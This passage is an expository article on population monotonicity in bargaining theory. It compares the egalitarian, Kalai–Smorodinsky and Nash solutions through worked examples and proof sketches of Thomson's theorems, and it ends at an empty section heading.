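# Population monotonicity and the choice between egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash bargaining when parties join or leave

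## Bargaining problems in which the number of parties changes

In economics and game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which several parties can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one. Most of the theory keeps the set of parties fixed. Population monotonicity, a condition the economist William Thomson introduced in 1983, requires that if newcomers arrive and the options of the parties already present stay the same, none of those parties ends up better off. Of the three best-known solutions, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions satisfy this condition, and the Nash solution violates it.

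### The bargaining problem

The model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which is about two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack each own a few small goods and have no money, so they can only barter. Each assigns a numerical utility to every good. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product of their gains is 60. No other trade, or lottery over trades, yields a larger product.

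Once the utilities are known, the analysis no longer needs the goods. Each possible agreement becomes a list of utilities, one for each party, and the feasible set, S, contains every list the parties could reach together. The disagreement point is the list of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. Nash set it to zero for both bargainers, which loses no generality because a utility scale of this kind has no natural zero. The unit of each scale remains arbitrary, and much of the later argument depends on this.

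Theorists usually make three assumptions about S. It is convex, meaning that if two agreements are available, the parties can also toss a coin between them, which gives each party the average of its two utilities. It is closed and bounded, so that nobody can obtain unlimited utility and every maximum exists. It allows free disposal, meaning that any party's utility can fall, down to zero, without affecting the others. To exclude trivial cases, theorists also assume that S contains at least one point at which every party gets more than zero.

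Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that this setup treats two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point as one problem, however different they are physically. Critics have objected to this feature, known as welfarism. It matters here because a phrase such as "no new resources" describes the physical situation, and the theory can express it only as a statement about sets of utilities.

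Party i's ideal utility, written a_i(S), is the most it could get in S if all the others received only their disagreement utility of zero. The ideal point a(S) lists these maxima for all parties and is usually not feasible.

A solution, or rule, is a function F that assigns to each problem S one point F(S) in S. When the population can change, F must be defined for every finite group that might form from a large pool of potential parties. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, explains that defining a rule this widely makes it possible to compare outcomes across problems with different numbers of parties, which gives more ways to narrow down the acceptable rules. Nash read his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on. Kıbrıs also describes a second reading, in which a rule is a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator might make.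 Population monotonicity fits mostly with the second reading, since it is defended on grounds of fairness.

### Three solutions

With the disagreement point at zero, the three rules have short formulas.

- The Nash solution is the point x in S that maximizes the product x_1 · x_2 · … · x_n.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point λ · a(S), with λ the largest number that keeps this point in S. Every party gets the same fraction λ of its ideal utility.
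- The egalitarian solution is the point (t, t, …, t), with t the largest number that keeps this point in S. Every party gains the same amount.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) axiomatized the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties, though Kıbrıs traces the rule to Howard Raiffa in 1953. The egalitarian solution goes back to *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Kalai, 1977) and depends on the assumption that utility can be compared between people.

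Kıbrıs applies all three rules to a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate for membership over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union wants a low tariff and the candidate wants a high one. Both get zero utility if the talks fail. The table gives the agreed tariff for three pairs of utility functions.

| Union's utility | Candidate's utility | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
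|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − t | √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2(1 − t) | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the two sides' positions are symmetric, and every rule gives them equal gains. In the middle row, the candidate is averse to risk, so its utility rises steeply at first and then flattens. Each side could still get at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalizes fractions of the ideal, agrees with the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains. Both give each side about 0.62. The Nash solution gives the Union 0.67 and the candidate 0.58.

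The bottom row differs from the top one only in the Union's unit of measurement, which doubles every number on its scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions leave the tariff at one half. The egalitarian solution raises it to two thirds, because equal gains on the new scales require the Union to concede more. Anyone who thinks the doubled numbers are just another way of writing down the same preferences will find this absurd. But if the numbers measure real benefit on a common scale, the Union had twice as much at stake, and equal benefit requires the higher tariff.

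### The companion axioms

An axiom in this literature is a property that a rule may or may not have. Population monotonicity always appears with some of the following axioms.

- Weak Pareto optimality: no feasible point gives every party more than F(S) does.
- Strict Pareto optimality: no feasible point gives some party more than F(S) does and no party less.
- Symmetry: if S stays the same under every exchange of the parties' positions, all of them get the same utility.
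- Anonymity: if the parties exchange names, their outcomes change places with them and nothing else happens.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant multiplies that party's outcome by the same constant and leaves the other outcomes alone.
- Contraction independence: if S shrinks to a smaller set that still contains F(S), the outcome stays at F(S).
- Continuity: a small change in S produces only a small change in F(S).
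- Individual monotonicity: if S expands and the ideal utilities of all parties other than i stay the same, party i does not lose.
- Strong monotonicity: if S expands in any way and the parties remain the same, nobody loses.

Most textbooks call contraction independence "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral name because it is disputed whether the discarded options are irrelevant. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a contraction can remove options in a way that favours particular parties, and that the outcome should then move in their favour. Nash himself had some misgivings by 1953. The chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) also warns against confusing contraction independence with Kenneth Arrow's condition in voting theory, which is different but shares the older name.

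For a fixed population of two parties, these axioms are enough to characterize each of the three rules. Nash proved that only his solution satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity and showed that only their solution satisfies the resulting axioms. With the disagreement point set at zero, only the egalitarian solution satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

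With two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is strictly Pareto optimal, and Kıbrıs lists it as Pareto optimal without qualification. With three or more parties, it may not be. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, describe a three-party problem in which the rule gives everyone one half although another feasible point is better for some and worse for none. They add that no rule for three or more parties combines Pareto efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. When groups can be of any size, it is therefore safe to assume only weak Pareto optimality for both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution.

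### Population monotonicity

Let P be a group of incumbents facing the problem S. Newcomers arrive, and the enlarged group Q, which contains P, faces the problem T. Population monotonicity is the following requirement on the rule F:

If the points of T at which every newcomer gets zero are exactly the points of S, then F_i(T) ≤ F_i(S) for every incumbent i in P.

The "if" clause states formally that there are no new resources. In *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, Thomson (2009) takes as the standard case a group that divides a bundle of goods and then has to divide the same bundle among more people. The divisions that give the newcomers nothing are exactly those that were available to the incumbents before. Holding the newcomers at zero in T therefore leaves exactly S.

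Free disposal makes it harmless to look only at cases in which the newcomers get zero. Any utilities the incumbents can get when the newcomers have more than zero are also possible when the newcomers have zero, because lowering the newcomers' utilities does not affect anyone else. Ignoring the newcomers' utilities therefore gives the same set of possible utilities for the incumbents as fixing the newcomers at zero. Under this condition, an incumbent's ideal utility also does not change when newcomers arrive, since it is already calculated with everybody else at zero.

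The condition is deliberately narrow. If a newcomer brings a tool, a skill or money, or changes what the others can do simply by being there, S and the cut through T differ and the axiom does not apply. Thomson accepts that such arrivals happen and argues only that the case of fixed resources is a revealing test of a rule. The formal condition is also slightly broader than the phrase it translates, because the axiom still applies when a newcomer brings something that only newcomers can use, which leaves the incumbents' options unchanged.

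Thomson's reason for the requirement is solidarity. Thomson (1983) wrote in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* that if supporting an additional person takes sacrifices, "then everybody should contribute". The chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) gives a longer version, in which a group has already settled its problem when a newcomer arrives whose claims it recognizes as no less legitimate than its own. Meeting those claims usually requires some incumbents to give something up. Applying the rule to the larger group might still leave another incumbent better off than before, which the axiom rules out.

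Population monotonicity requires only that no incumbent gain when newcomers arrive. An incumbent may contribute nothing, and there is no limit on how unequal the contributions may be. Taken alone, the condition excludes very little. A rule that gives everybody zero satisfies it. So does a rule that ranks all potential parties in a fixed order and gives the highest-ranked one present its ideal utility and everyone else zero. When newcomers arrive, the favoured incumbent either keeps the same ideal utility or loses everything to someone higher in the order, and the other incumbents stay at zero. This dictatorial rule is also weakly Pareto optimal, scale invariant, contraction independent and continuous, but it is not symmetric.

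Population monotonicity narrows the set of solutions once symmetry or anonymity is added to the other axioms. Thomson's 1983 paper on a growing population combined it with scale invariance to obtain the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. His other 1983 paper on the subject, *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution*, used contraction independence instead and obtained the egalitarian solution. Thomson and Lensberg (1989) then reworked much of bargaining theory for a variable number of parties and found that the egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions remained central.

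### The same name in coalition games

In coalition games, "population monotonicity" means that nobody already present loses when others join, which seems to be the opposite of its meaning in bargaining. Every possible group in such a game has a worth, the total it could earn by working together, and the task is to divide the worth of the group that forms. Sprumont (1990) brought the name into this field in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*.

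The two uses are compatible because they apply to different cases. In *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, written in 1993, Sonmez (2014) says that incumbents should not gain if newcomers leave opportunities unchanged, and should not lose if newcomers expand them. His main example is a runway shared by several airlines. Its cost depends only on the longest runway any airline needs, so an extra airline means an extra payer. Sonmez shows that under the nucleolus, a well-known method of division, no incumbent's fee rises when another airline joins.

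He also gives a four-player game in which the nucleolus fails the test. Without player 4, players 1, 2 and 3 get 2/3 each. When player 4 joins, players 2 and 3 rise to 11/6 and player 1 drops to 1/2. Player 1's loss is the violation in the coalition game, but if the same numbers had come from dividing a fixed stock of goods, the violation would be the gains of players 2 and 3. The coalition-game sense is still in use, for instance in *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games* (Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels, 2024). From here on, the term has only Thomson's meaning.

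### Two machines and four parties

A small example shows the axiom at work. There are two machines, each with one unit of running time. Party A has a job that needs both machines at once. Party B's job runs on machine 1 alone. Parties C and D have jobs that run on machine 2 alone. Each party's utility is the amount of time its job runs, which the small letters a, b, c and d stand for. With all four parties present, the limits are

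a + b ≤ 1 (machine 1) and a + c + d ≤ 1 (machine 2).

At first there are only A and B. C joins them, then D, and neither newcomer brings a machine. Setting d to zero in the limits above gives the problem that A, B and C faced, and setting c to zero as well gives the problem that A and B faced. Both arrivals therefore meet the condition in the axiom.

Any party could have a full unit of time if the others had none. Every ideal utility is therefore 1, and the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide at each stage.

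| Parties present | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| A, B and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| A, B, C and D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Nobody loses when C arrives, because A was using machine 2 for only half the time and C takes the idle half. When D arrives, A, C and D must share machine 2, and equal shares give them a third each. B also drops to a third, although D never uses machine 1. Machine 1 then stands idle for a third of the time while B could be using it. The outcome is therefore only weakly Pareto optimal, since no alternative gives all four parties more but B could gain without anyone else losing. The axiom would allow B to keep the half it had before D came. B drops to a third because the two rules require equal gains or equal fractions.

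Read from the bottom up, the table shows what happens when parties leave. If D leaves and its machine time returns to the common pool, the other three go from a third to a half. In general, reversing the inequality in population monotonicity shows that no remaining party loses when someone gives up their claim and the resources stay behind.

The problem is different when a party leaves and takes its payoff with it. Suppose D leaves but keeps its third of machine 2. The limits for the rest are now a + b ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 2/3. The natural requirement here is that the remaining parties keep what they had, since D's share was settled and its departure frees no capacity. Vartiainen calls the two-party version of this requirement bilateral stability, and credits Terje Lensberg, Thomson's co-author, with using it as part of a new axiomatic basis for the Nash solution. Formally, stability holds the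 departed parties at the utilities they received, whereas population monotonicity holds them at zero.

The machine example shows that a rule can treat arrivals as solidarity requires and still reopen a settled division when somebody leaves with their share. After D leaves with its third, the egalitarian solution still gives A, B and C a third each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes the division. A and C could now each get at most 2/3, while B could still get a full unit, so equal fractions of the ideal mean 1/3 for A, 1/3 for C and 1/2 for B. B's share rises by half, even though D's departure freed no machine time.

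## The case for Kalai–Smorodinsky, which shares the burden without comparing utilities

People who favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution usually think that a newcomer's claim is as good as anyone else's, so all the incumbents should help to meet it. They also tend to think that nobody can tell whether a unit of one party's utility is worth more than a unit of another's, so the rule should not depend on an answer. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fits both views because it measures each party's utility as a fraction of the most that party could have had. These fractions have no units, so the rule can ask everyone to contribute fairly without comparing the utility each gives up.

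Utilities record only how a person ranks lotteries, so the unit of each scale is arbitrary. In *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, Lensberg (1985) explains that scale invariance keeps the outcome from depending on information the model does not contain. In *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) compare a change of unit to weighing a cake in pounds instead of kilograms, which should not alter how two people divide it.

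Suppose two parties divide one unit of a good. The first party's utility is the square root of the amount it gets, and the second party's utility is the amount itself. Either would have a utility of 1 if it took everything, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both a utility of 0.62. If a third party arrives with the same utility function as the second, all three get 0.41, so each incumbent loses about a third of its utility. If the second party's utility were measured in units a hundred times smaller, it would fall from 62 to 41, which is the same proportional loss.

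The shape of a utility function still affects the outcome, even though its units do not. Kıbrıs reports that under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, as the Union does in his tariff example.

In the introduction to a 2010 collection, quoted in *Bargaining Solutions* (2011), Thomson bases the case for Kalai–Smorodinsky over Nash mainly on monotonicity axioms, which he describes as "readily understood and endorsed by the man on the street". He adds that the egalitarian solution relies on comparing utilities, which may be an advantage or a limitation depending on the context.

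### Equal gains and equal sacrifices

Giving everyone the same fraction of their ideal utility is also a compromise between having everyone gain the same amount and having everyone sacrifice the same amount, measured from their ideal utility. In the tariff negotiation where the Union's utility is 2(1 − t) and the candidate's is t, equal gains require a tariff of 2/3, equal sacrifices require 1/3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 1/2.

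Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proved that among scale-invariant rules for two parties, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always gives each party at least the smaller of the amounts that the two ideas would give it. So someone who sees merit in both ideas but does not trust the utility comparisons each requires has a reason to choose this rule.

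Rachmilevitch also states that no scale-invariant rule has this property for three or more parties, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution itself lacks it, but omits the counterexample. The statement appears to be mistaken. Let e be the largest feasible equal gain and s the smallest feasible equal sacrifice. A lottery that picks equal gains with probability s/(e + s), and equal sacrifices otherwise, gives every party the fraction e/(e + s) of its ideal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party at least that fraction, so a party whose ideal is e + s or more gets at least e, and a party with a smaller ideal gets at least its ideal minus s. The solution therefore has the property for groups of any size, provided that an outcome with equal sacrifices exists. Uniqueness fails for larger groups, because a rule that improves on the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome at nobody's expense also has the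 property.

### Thomson's theorem

Thomson's theorem about growing populations is stronger, because it applies to groups of every size and leaves only one rule. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, Thomson proved the following:

A rule satisfies weak Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity if and only if it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

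The abstract of the 1983 paper lists "Pareto-optimality" without specifying whether it is weak or strict. For problems with free disposal and groups of any size, it has to be weak. Suppose A and B share one machine while C has another to itself, and each could use a full unit of time. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them half a unit, although C could have twice as much without taking anything from A or B. If the axiom required strict Pareto optimality, no rule would satisfy all five axioms.

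Thomson and Lensberg's 1989 book uses weak Pareto optimality. Its chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* lists the condition as an axiom, carried over from the chapter on Kalai–Smorodinsky. Writers in this field often omit the word "weak". Kapeller and Steinerberger, for instance, define Pareto optimality with a formula for the weak condition but then describe the strict one in words.

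### Why the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is population monotonic

Let S be the incumbents' bargaining problem, and let T be the problem after newcomers arrive without adding resources. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every incumbent the same fraction λ of its ideal utility in S, and gives every party the same fraction μ of its ideal utility in T.

Such an arrival leaves the incumbents' ideal utilities unchanged, so an incumbent with ideal utility a_i goes from λ · a_i to μ · a_i. The incumbents' new utilities therefore lie on the same ray from the origin as their old ones.

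Because of free disposal, the incumbents' new utilities were also feasible in S. Since λ · a(S) was the highest point of S on that ray, μ cannot exceed λ, and no incumbent gains.

The argument shows that every incumbent's utility changes by the same factor, μ/λ, which is more than the axiom requires. If one incumbent has to contribute, all do, in the same proportion. This comes closer than the axiom alone to the solidarity that *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives as the axiom's purpose.

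### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

The other half of the theorem is easiest to follow with two incumbents. Let F be any rule that satisfies the five axioms, and let S be a problem for parties 1 and 2. Because F is scale invariant, we can assume that both ideal utilities are 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then (x, x) for some x between 1/2 and 1. The lower bound on x holds because the parties can toss a coin to decide which of them gets its ideal.

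Now bring in party 3 and build a larger problem, T, in this way:

1. Keep S as the set of options for parties 1 and 2.
2. Put a copy of S on parties 2 and 3, with party 2 in the role that party 1 has in S and party 3 in the role of party 2.
3. Put another copy on parties 3 and 1, with party 3 in the role of party 1 and party 1 in the role of party 2.
4. Add the point (x, x, x), all lotteries over these options, and everything that free disposal then allows.

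Party 3's arrival gives the incumbents no new options. If party 3 gets zero, party 2 gets at most 1 and party 1 gets nothing in the copy on parties 2 and 3, which S already allowed. S also already allowed the outcomes in the copy on parties 3 and 1, where party 1 gets at most 1 and party 2 gets nothing. The added point becomes (x, x), which is also in S. Since S is convex, lotteries over its points add nothing either. Population monotonicity therefore applies to the step from S to T.

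The problem T stays the same if party 1 moves into party 2's position, party 2 into party 3's and party 3 into party 1's. Anonymity then requires F to give all three the same utility, t. If t were larger than x, the point (t, t) would belong to S and lie above (x, x), which is impossible. If t were smaller than x, all three parties would prefer (x, x, x), and F would violate weak Pareto optimality. So F(T) is (x, x, x). Symmetry would not be enough for this step, because T may change if parties 1 and 2 swap positions while party 3 stays where it is.

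By population monotonicity, neither incumbent gained when party 3 arrived, so both had at least x in S. Neither can have had more than x. If x is 1, both already have their ideals. If x is less than 1, suppose S contained a point (y, x) with y greater than x. Combining it with a small chance of party 2's ideal outcome would give both parties more than x, contradicting the choice of x. The same argument works with the parties reversed. Hence F(S) is (x, x), the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. This completes the proof for two incumbents without using continuity.

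Larger groups require two changes, and the first is to add more newcomers. With three incumbents and a single newcomer, different copies of S would share two parties. A copy could then offer two incumbents a combination of utilities that S did not allow, so the newcomer would have brought new options. Adding enough newcomers that any two copies share at most one party prevents this. For three incumbents, four newcomers are enough, making seven parties in total. Number the incumbents 1, 2 and 4 and the newcomers 3, 5, 6 and 7, and put copies of S on the groups 1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2 and 7-1-3, keeping the roles in that order. Any two of these groups have exactly one member in common, and moving every party one place around the circle leaves the arrangement unchanged. The rest of the argument shows, as before, that every incumbent had at least x in S. Similar arrangements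 exist for larger groups.

The second change is at the end of the proof, where continuity is needed because, with three or more incumbents, S may contain a point that gives some party more than x and nobody less, as in the example where C has its own machine. We enlarge S slightly by adding a point just beyond (x, x, x) on the same ray, together with the lotteries and lower points that come with it. In the enlarged problem, nobody can do better than at the added point without someone else losing, so F must select it. As the added point approaches (x, x, x), the enlarged problem approaches S, so by continuity F must choose (x, x, x) in S as well.

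### What each axiom contributes

Without weak Pareto optimality, a rule could give everybody half of their Kalai–Smorodinsky utility and still satisfy the other four axioms. When the population is fixed, a weaker condition can sometimes replace Pareto optimality. Alvin Roth showed this for the Nash solution by requiring only that every party do better than at the disagreement point, and *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) derives analogous results for Kalai–Smorodinsky. The same substitution would not work in Thomson's theorem, because half of the Kalai–Smorodinsky utility is still better than disagreement.

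Anonymity rules out favouritism. Without it, a rule could always give one named party twice the fraction of its ideal utility that every other party gets. The same proof would show that this rule is population monotonic, because the favoured party's ideal utility does not change when others arrive.

Scale invariance is the only one of the theorem's five axioms that the egalitarian solution violates, so a defender of that solution has to reject it. The axiom also excludes many rules between the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. One such rule selects the highest feasible point at which utilities are proportional to the square roots of the ideal utilities. Under this rule, a party whose ideal utility is four times another's gets twice as much utility. Kalai–Smorodinsky would give it four times as much, and the egalitarian solution would give both parties the same amount.

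Continuity excludes isolated exceptions. One such rule agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky everywhere except in the problem where A and B share a machine and C has its own. There it gives half a unit each to A and B and a full unit to C, and it does the same in every relabelled or rescaled version of that problem. This rule satisfies the other four axioms. C gets no more than it would with only A or only B present, and if a fourth party arrives, the rule returns to Kalai–Smorodinsky and nobody gains. But a tiny change in the options would cut C's time from a full unit to about a half. The exception makes better use of C's machine, so some people may think that requiring continuity sacrifices too much here.

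Finally, population monotonicity excludes the Nash solution, which satisfies the other four axioms.

### The original argument from individual monotonicity

The first argument for the rule, which did not concern arrivals, was Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 objection that a party can lose under the Nash solution when the options change in its favour. Kapeller and Steinerberger illustrate this with two problems in which the Nash outcome moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). In one simple pair with these outcomes, the first problem consists of the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) and all lotteries over them. The second adds the point (0.8, 0.65) and the lotteries it makes possible.

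At every utility level for party 1, party 2 can now get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. Yet party 2's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.65 under the Nash solution, which moves to the new point because the product of utilities there is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 at the old one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome does not move, because both ideal utilities are still 1 and (0.7, 0.7) is still on the boundary.

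Individual monotonicity rules out such losses, and Kıbrıs uses it in a short proof of the two-party theorem. Both ideal utilities are again set to 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome in S is some point (x, x). The smaller problem made up of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (x, x) and the lotteries over them is symmetric, so its outcome must be (x, x). Expanding this problem to S leaves both ideal utilities at 1. Neither party may lose from the expansion, and neither can gain without the other losing, so the outcome in S is also (x, x).

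Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof has the same structure as Thomson's. Both find a related problem whose outcome must be x for everyone, then use monotonicity to show that nobody can get less than x in S. The related problem has fewer options for the same parties in Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof, and more parties in Thomson's. Kıbrıs also mentions Roth's observation that Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof doesn't need full individual monotonicity, only that nobody loses when the set of options expands without changing anyone's ideal utility.

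Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, describes weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance as common ground between the two solutions. No rule can satisfy these three axioms along with both contraction independence and individual monotonicity, so anyone who accepts the three has to choose between the other two.

### Are ideal utilities only remote hopes?

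The main objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it depends on the ideal point. A party reaches its ideal utility only if everyone else settles for nothing, which nobody expects them to do. It seems odd that such an unlikely outcome should affect a reasonable compromise.

Suppose we add the point (1.2, 0) to the first problem in the previous example, instead of (0.8, 0.65). The new point raises party 1's ideal from 1 to 1.2 and gives party 2 nothing. The Nash solution stays at (0.7, 0.7), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.75, 0.63). Party 2 therefore loses about a tenth of its utility because of an option it would never accept.

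One reply is that unchosen options can still show how much a party has at stake. Suppose two parties share one unit of machine time equally, then learn that party 2's job never needs more than half a unit. Under the Nash solution the division stays equal, so party 2 gets all the time it can use and party 1 gets half of what it can use. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 2/3 of a unit to party 1 and 1/3 to party 2, so each gets two thirds of what it can use. The discovery removed only options that favoured party 2, the kind of one-sided change that Luce and Raiffa had in mind. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* notes that several later versions of contraction independence apply only when the removal of options is in some sense balanced.

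*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to cooperation between distant agents, includes an axiom of this sort when discussing Kalai–Smorodinsky for n parties. Removing other options must not change the outcome if all ideal utilities shrink in the same proportion. The paper still considers the rule less suitable than Nash's for its purpose. It describes the rule's fairness as the idea that parties with better options should end up better off, and notes that stability against breakaway coalitions can secure this instead. That alternative requires that some of the parties can achieve something without the rest, and Lensberg stresses that no smaller group can do so in the pure bargaining problem.

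A sceptic can dismiss individual monotonicity as assuming what it should prove, because it refers to ideal utilities. Thomson's theorem allows a better reply because none of its five axioms refers to them. Ideal utilities enter the proof because an incumbent's ideal utility is what it would get if it were the only party present. By weak Pareto optimality, a lone party takes the best available option. When several parties divide a fixed stock of goods, each party's ideal utility is therefore what it would get from the same stock before anyone else arrived. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lets every party keep the same fraction of what it would have had alone.

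This reply is convincing for a stock of goods that any party could use alone. It is much weaker for Lensberg's example of several firms planning a joint venture, which can't go ahead unless all of them agree. A firm's ideal utility there is what it would earn if its partners did their share of the work and took none of the profit. No firm could have earned that much alone, so the objection that the ideal is a remote hope still largely holds.

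## The case for the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains on a common scale

The egalitarian solution does not use ideal utilities, so it avoids the objection that parties have little hope of reaching them. However, it requires measuring all the parties' gains on one scale. Supporters of the rule argue that, where such a scale exists, equal gains are what people mean by sharing a burden equally.

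Suppose two households share a generator that has 24 units of fuel a day, and each household's utility is its daily hours of light. The first household burns one unit an hour. The second has bad wiring and burns two. The egalitarian solution gives each 8 hours. When a third household with good wiring joins, all three get 6 hours, so each incumbent gives up 2 hours.

Before a third household arrives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first household 12 hours of light and the second 6, because each could have twice that alone. After the arrival, they get 8 and 4, and the newcomer gets 8. Each incumbent loses a third of its light, but the second household gets half as much as its neighbours because of its wiring. An egalitarian sees no reason why an hour of light should count for less in that house. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, describe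 the underlying idea as equal compensation for cooperating, measured in utilities that people can compare.

Equalizing gains can require one party to give up a lot, though. If the second household burned 23 units an hour, the egalitarian solution would give each household 1 hour of light, although the first could have 24 hours alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give the first household 12 hours and the second about half an hour. Anyone who finds the egalitarian result unacceptable has a reason to reject the rule, even when nobody disputes the common scale.

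### Thomson's theorem with contraction independence

In *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution*, Thomson proved the following:

A rule satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, contraction independence, continuity and population monotonicity if and only if it is the egalitarian solution.

As *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* points out, the axioms for the egalitarian solution are those for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with contraction independence in place of scale invariance. The proof also needs only symmetry, whereas the one for Kalai–Smorodinsky used anonymity. No rule can satisfy both scale invariance and contraction independence alongside the other axioms, because it would have to be both solutions at once. Someone who accepts the shared axioms therefore has to decide which of these two to give up.

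The usual defence of contraction independence is that an option judged best among many should look at least as good when it has fewer rivals. Luce and Raiffa objected that some contractions weaken one party's position. Peitler (2024) explains in *Rational Bargaining* that whether this objection succeeds depends partly on whether the units of utility are meaningful. If they are not, the ideal utilities are the only basis for comparing the parties, so removing a party's best option changes that basis and can change how all the remaining options look. If the units are meaningful, the remaining options are worth exactly what they were before.

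Peitler's own theorems are about utilitarian rules, which maximize a sum of utilities, and involve a similar exchange of axioms. If he requires scale invariance, and contraction independence only when the ideal point stays the same, he obtains the rule that maximizes the sum of the parties' utilities, each measured as a fraction of that party's ideal. If he instead drops scale invariance and requires contraction independence in full, he obtains the rule that maximizes the plain sum.

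The earlier case of two parties sharing one machine illustrates the disagreement. When it turns out that party 2 never needs more than half a unit of time, the egalitarian solution keeps the equal division. If running time is the right measure of benefit, this discovery gives party 1 no claim to more time.

### The proof

The egalitarian solution is population monotonic because any equal gain that is feasible after newcomers arrive was already feasible for the incumbents. The incumbents already had the largest feasible equal gain, so they cannot gain more when others join. The solution is also contraction independent because, if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the highest point with equal gains, that point is still the highest.

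For the other direction, let F be any rule that satisfies the five axioms. Let S be the incumbents' problem, and let x be the gain that the egalitarian solution gives each of them. We want to show that F also gives each of them x.

1. Add newcomers until the enlarged group Q has so many members, |Q|, that no point of S has a total utility above |Q| · x.
2. Consider the problem in which the members of Q can divide a total utility of |Q| · x in any way they like. It is symmetric, so by symmetry and weak Pareto optimality F gives everyone x.
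3. Cut this problem down to a smaller one, T, by keeping only the points at which the incumbents' utilities form a point of S. The point at which everyone gets x survives the cut, because (x, …, x) belongs to S. By contraction independence, F still chooses it.
4. Hold the newcomers at zero in T. The incumbents can then reach exactly the points of S, since step 1 ensured that the limit on total utility excludes none of them. Population monotonicity therefore applies to the step from S to T, and every incumbent had at least x in S.

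If S contains no point that gives some incumbent more than x and nobody less, the proof is complete. Otherwise we use continuity, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof. We add a point slightly beyond (x, …, x) on the same ray, which F must then choose, and let that point approach (x, …, x).

For example, suppose A alone could get 10, B alone could get 1, and they can reach any point with a/10 + b ≤ 1. The largest equal gains they can reach are 10/11 each, or about 0.91. The largest total in S is 10, so step 1 requires eleven parties, nine of them newcomers. In step 2, the eleven divide a total of 10 and get 10/11 each. Step 3 restores the limit a/10 + b ≤ 1, which that outcome meets exactly. A and B must therefore have had at least 10/11 each before the newcomers arrived. More lopsided problems need more newcomers, so the argument relies on an unlimited pool of potential parties.

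The other two solutions both give A 5 and B 1/2 in this S, but they fail at different steps. The Nash solution passes the first three steps but gives everyone 10/11 in T, so B gains, from 1/2 to 10/11, when nine newcomers arrive with nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails at step 3. The cut lowers B's ideal utility from 10 to 1 and leaves everyone else's at 10, so B's utility falls from 0.91 to about 0.10, while the other ten parties' utilities rise to about 0.99.

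### What becomes possible without each axiom

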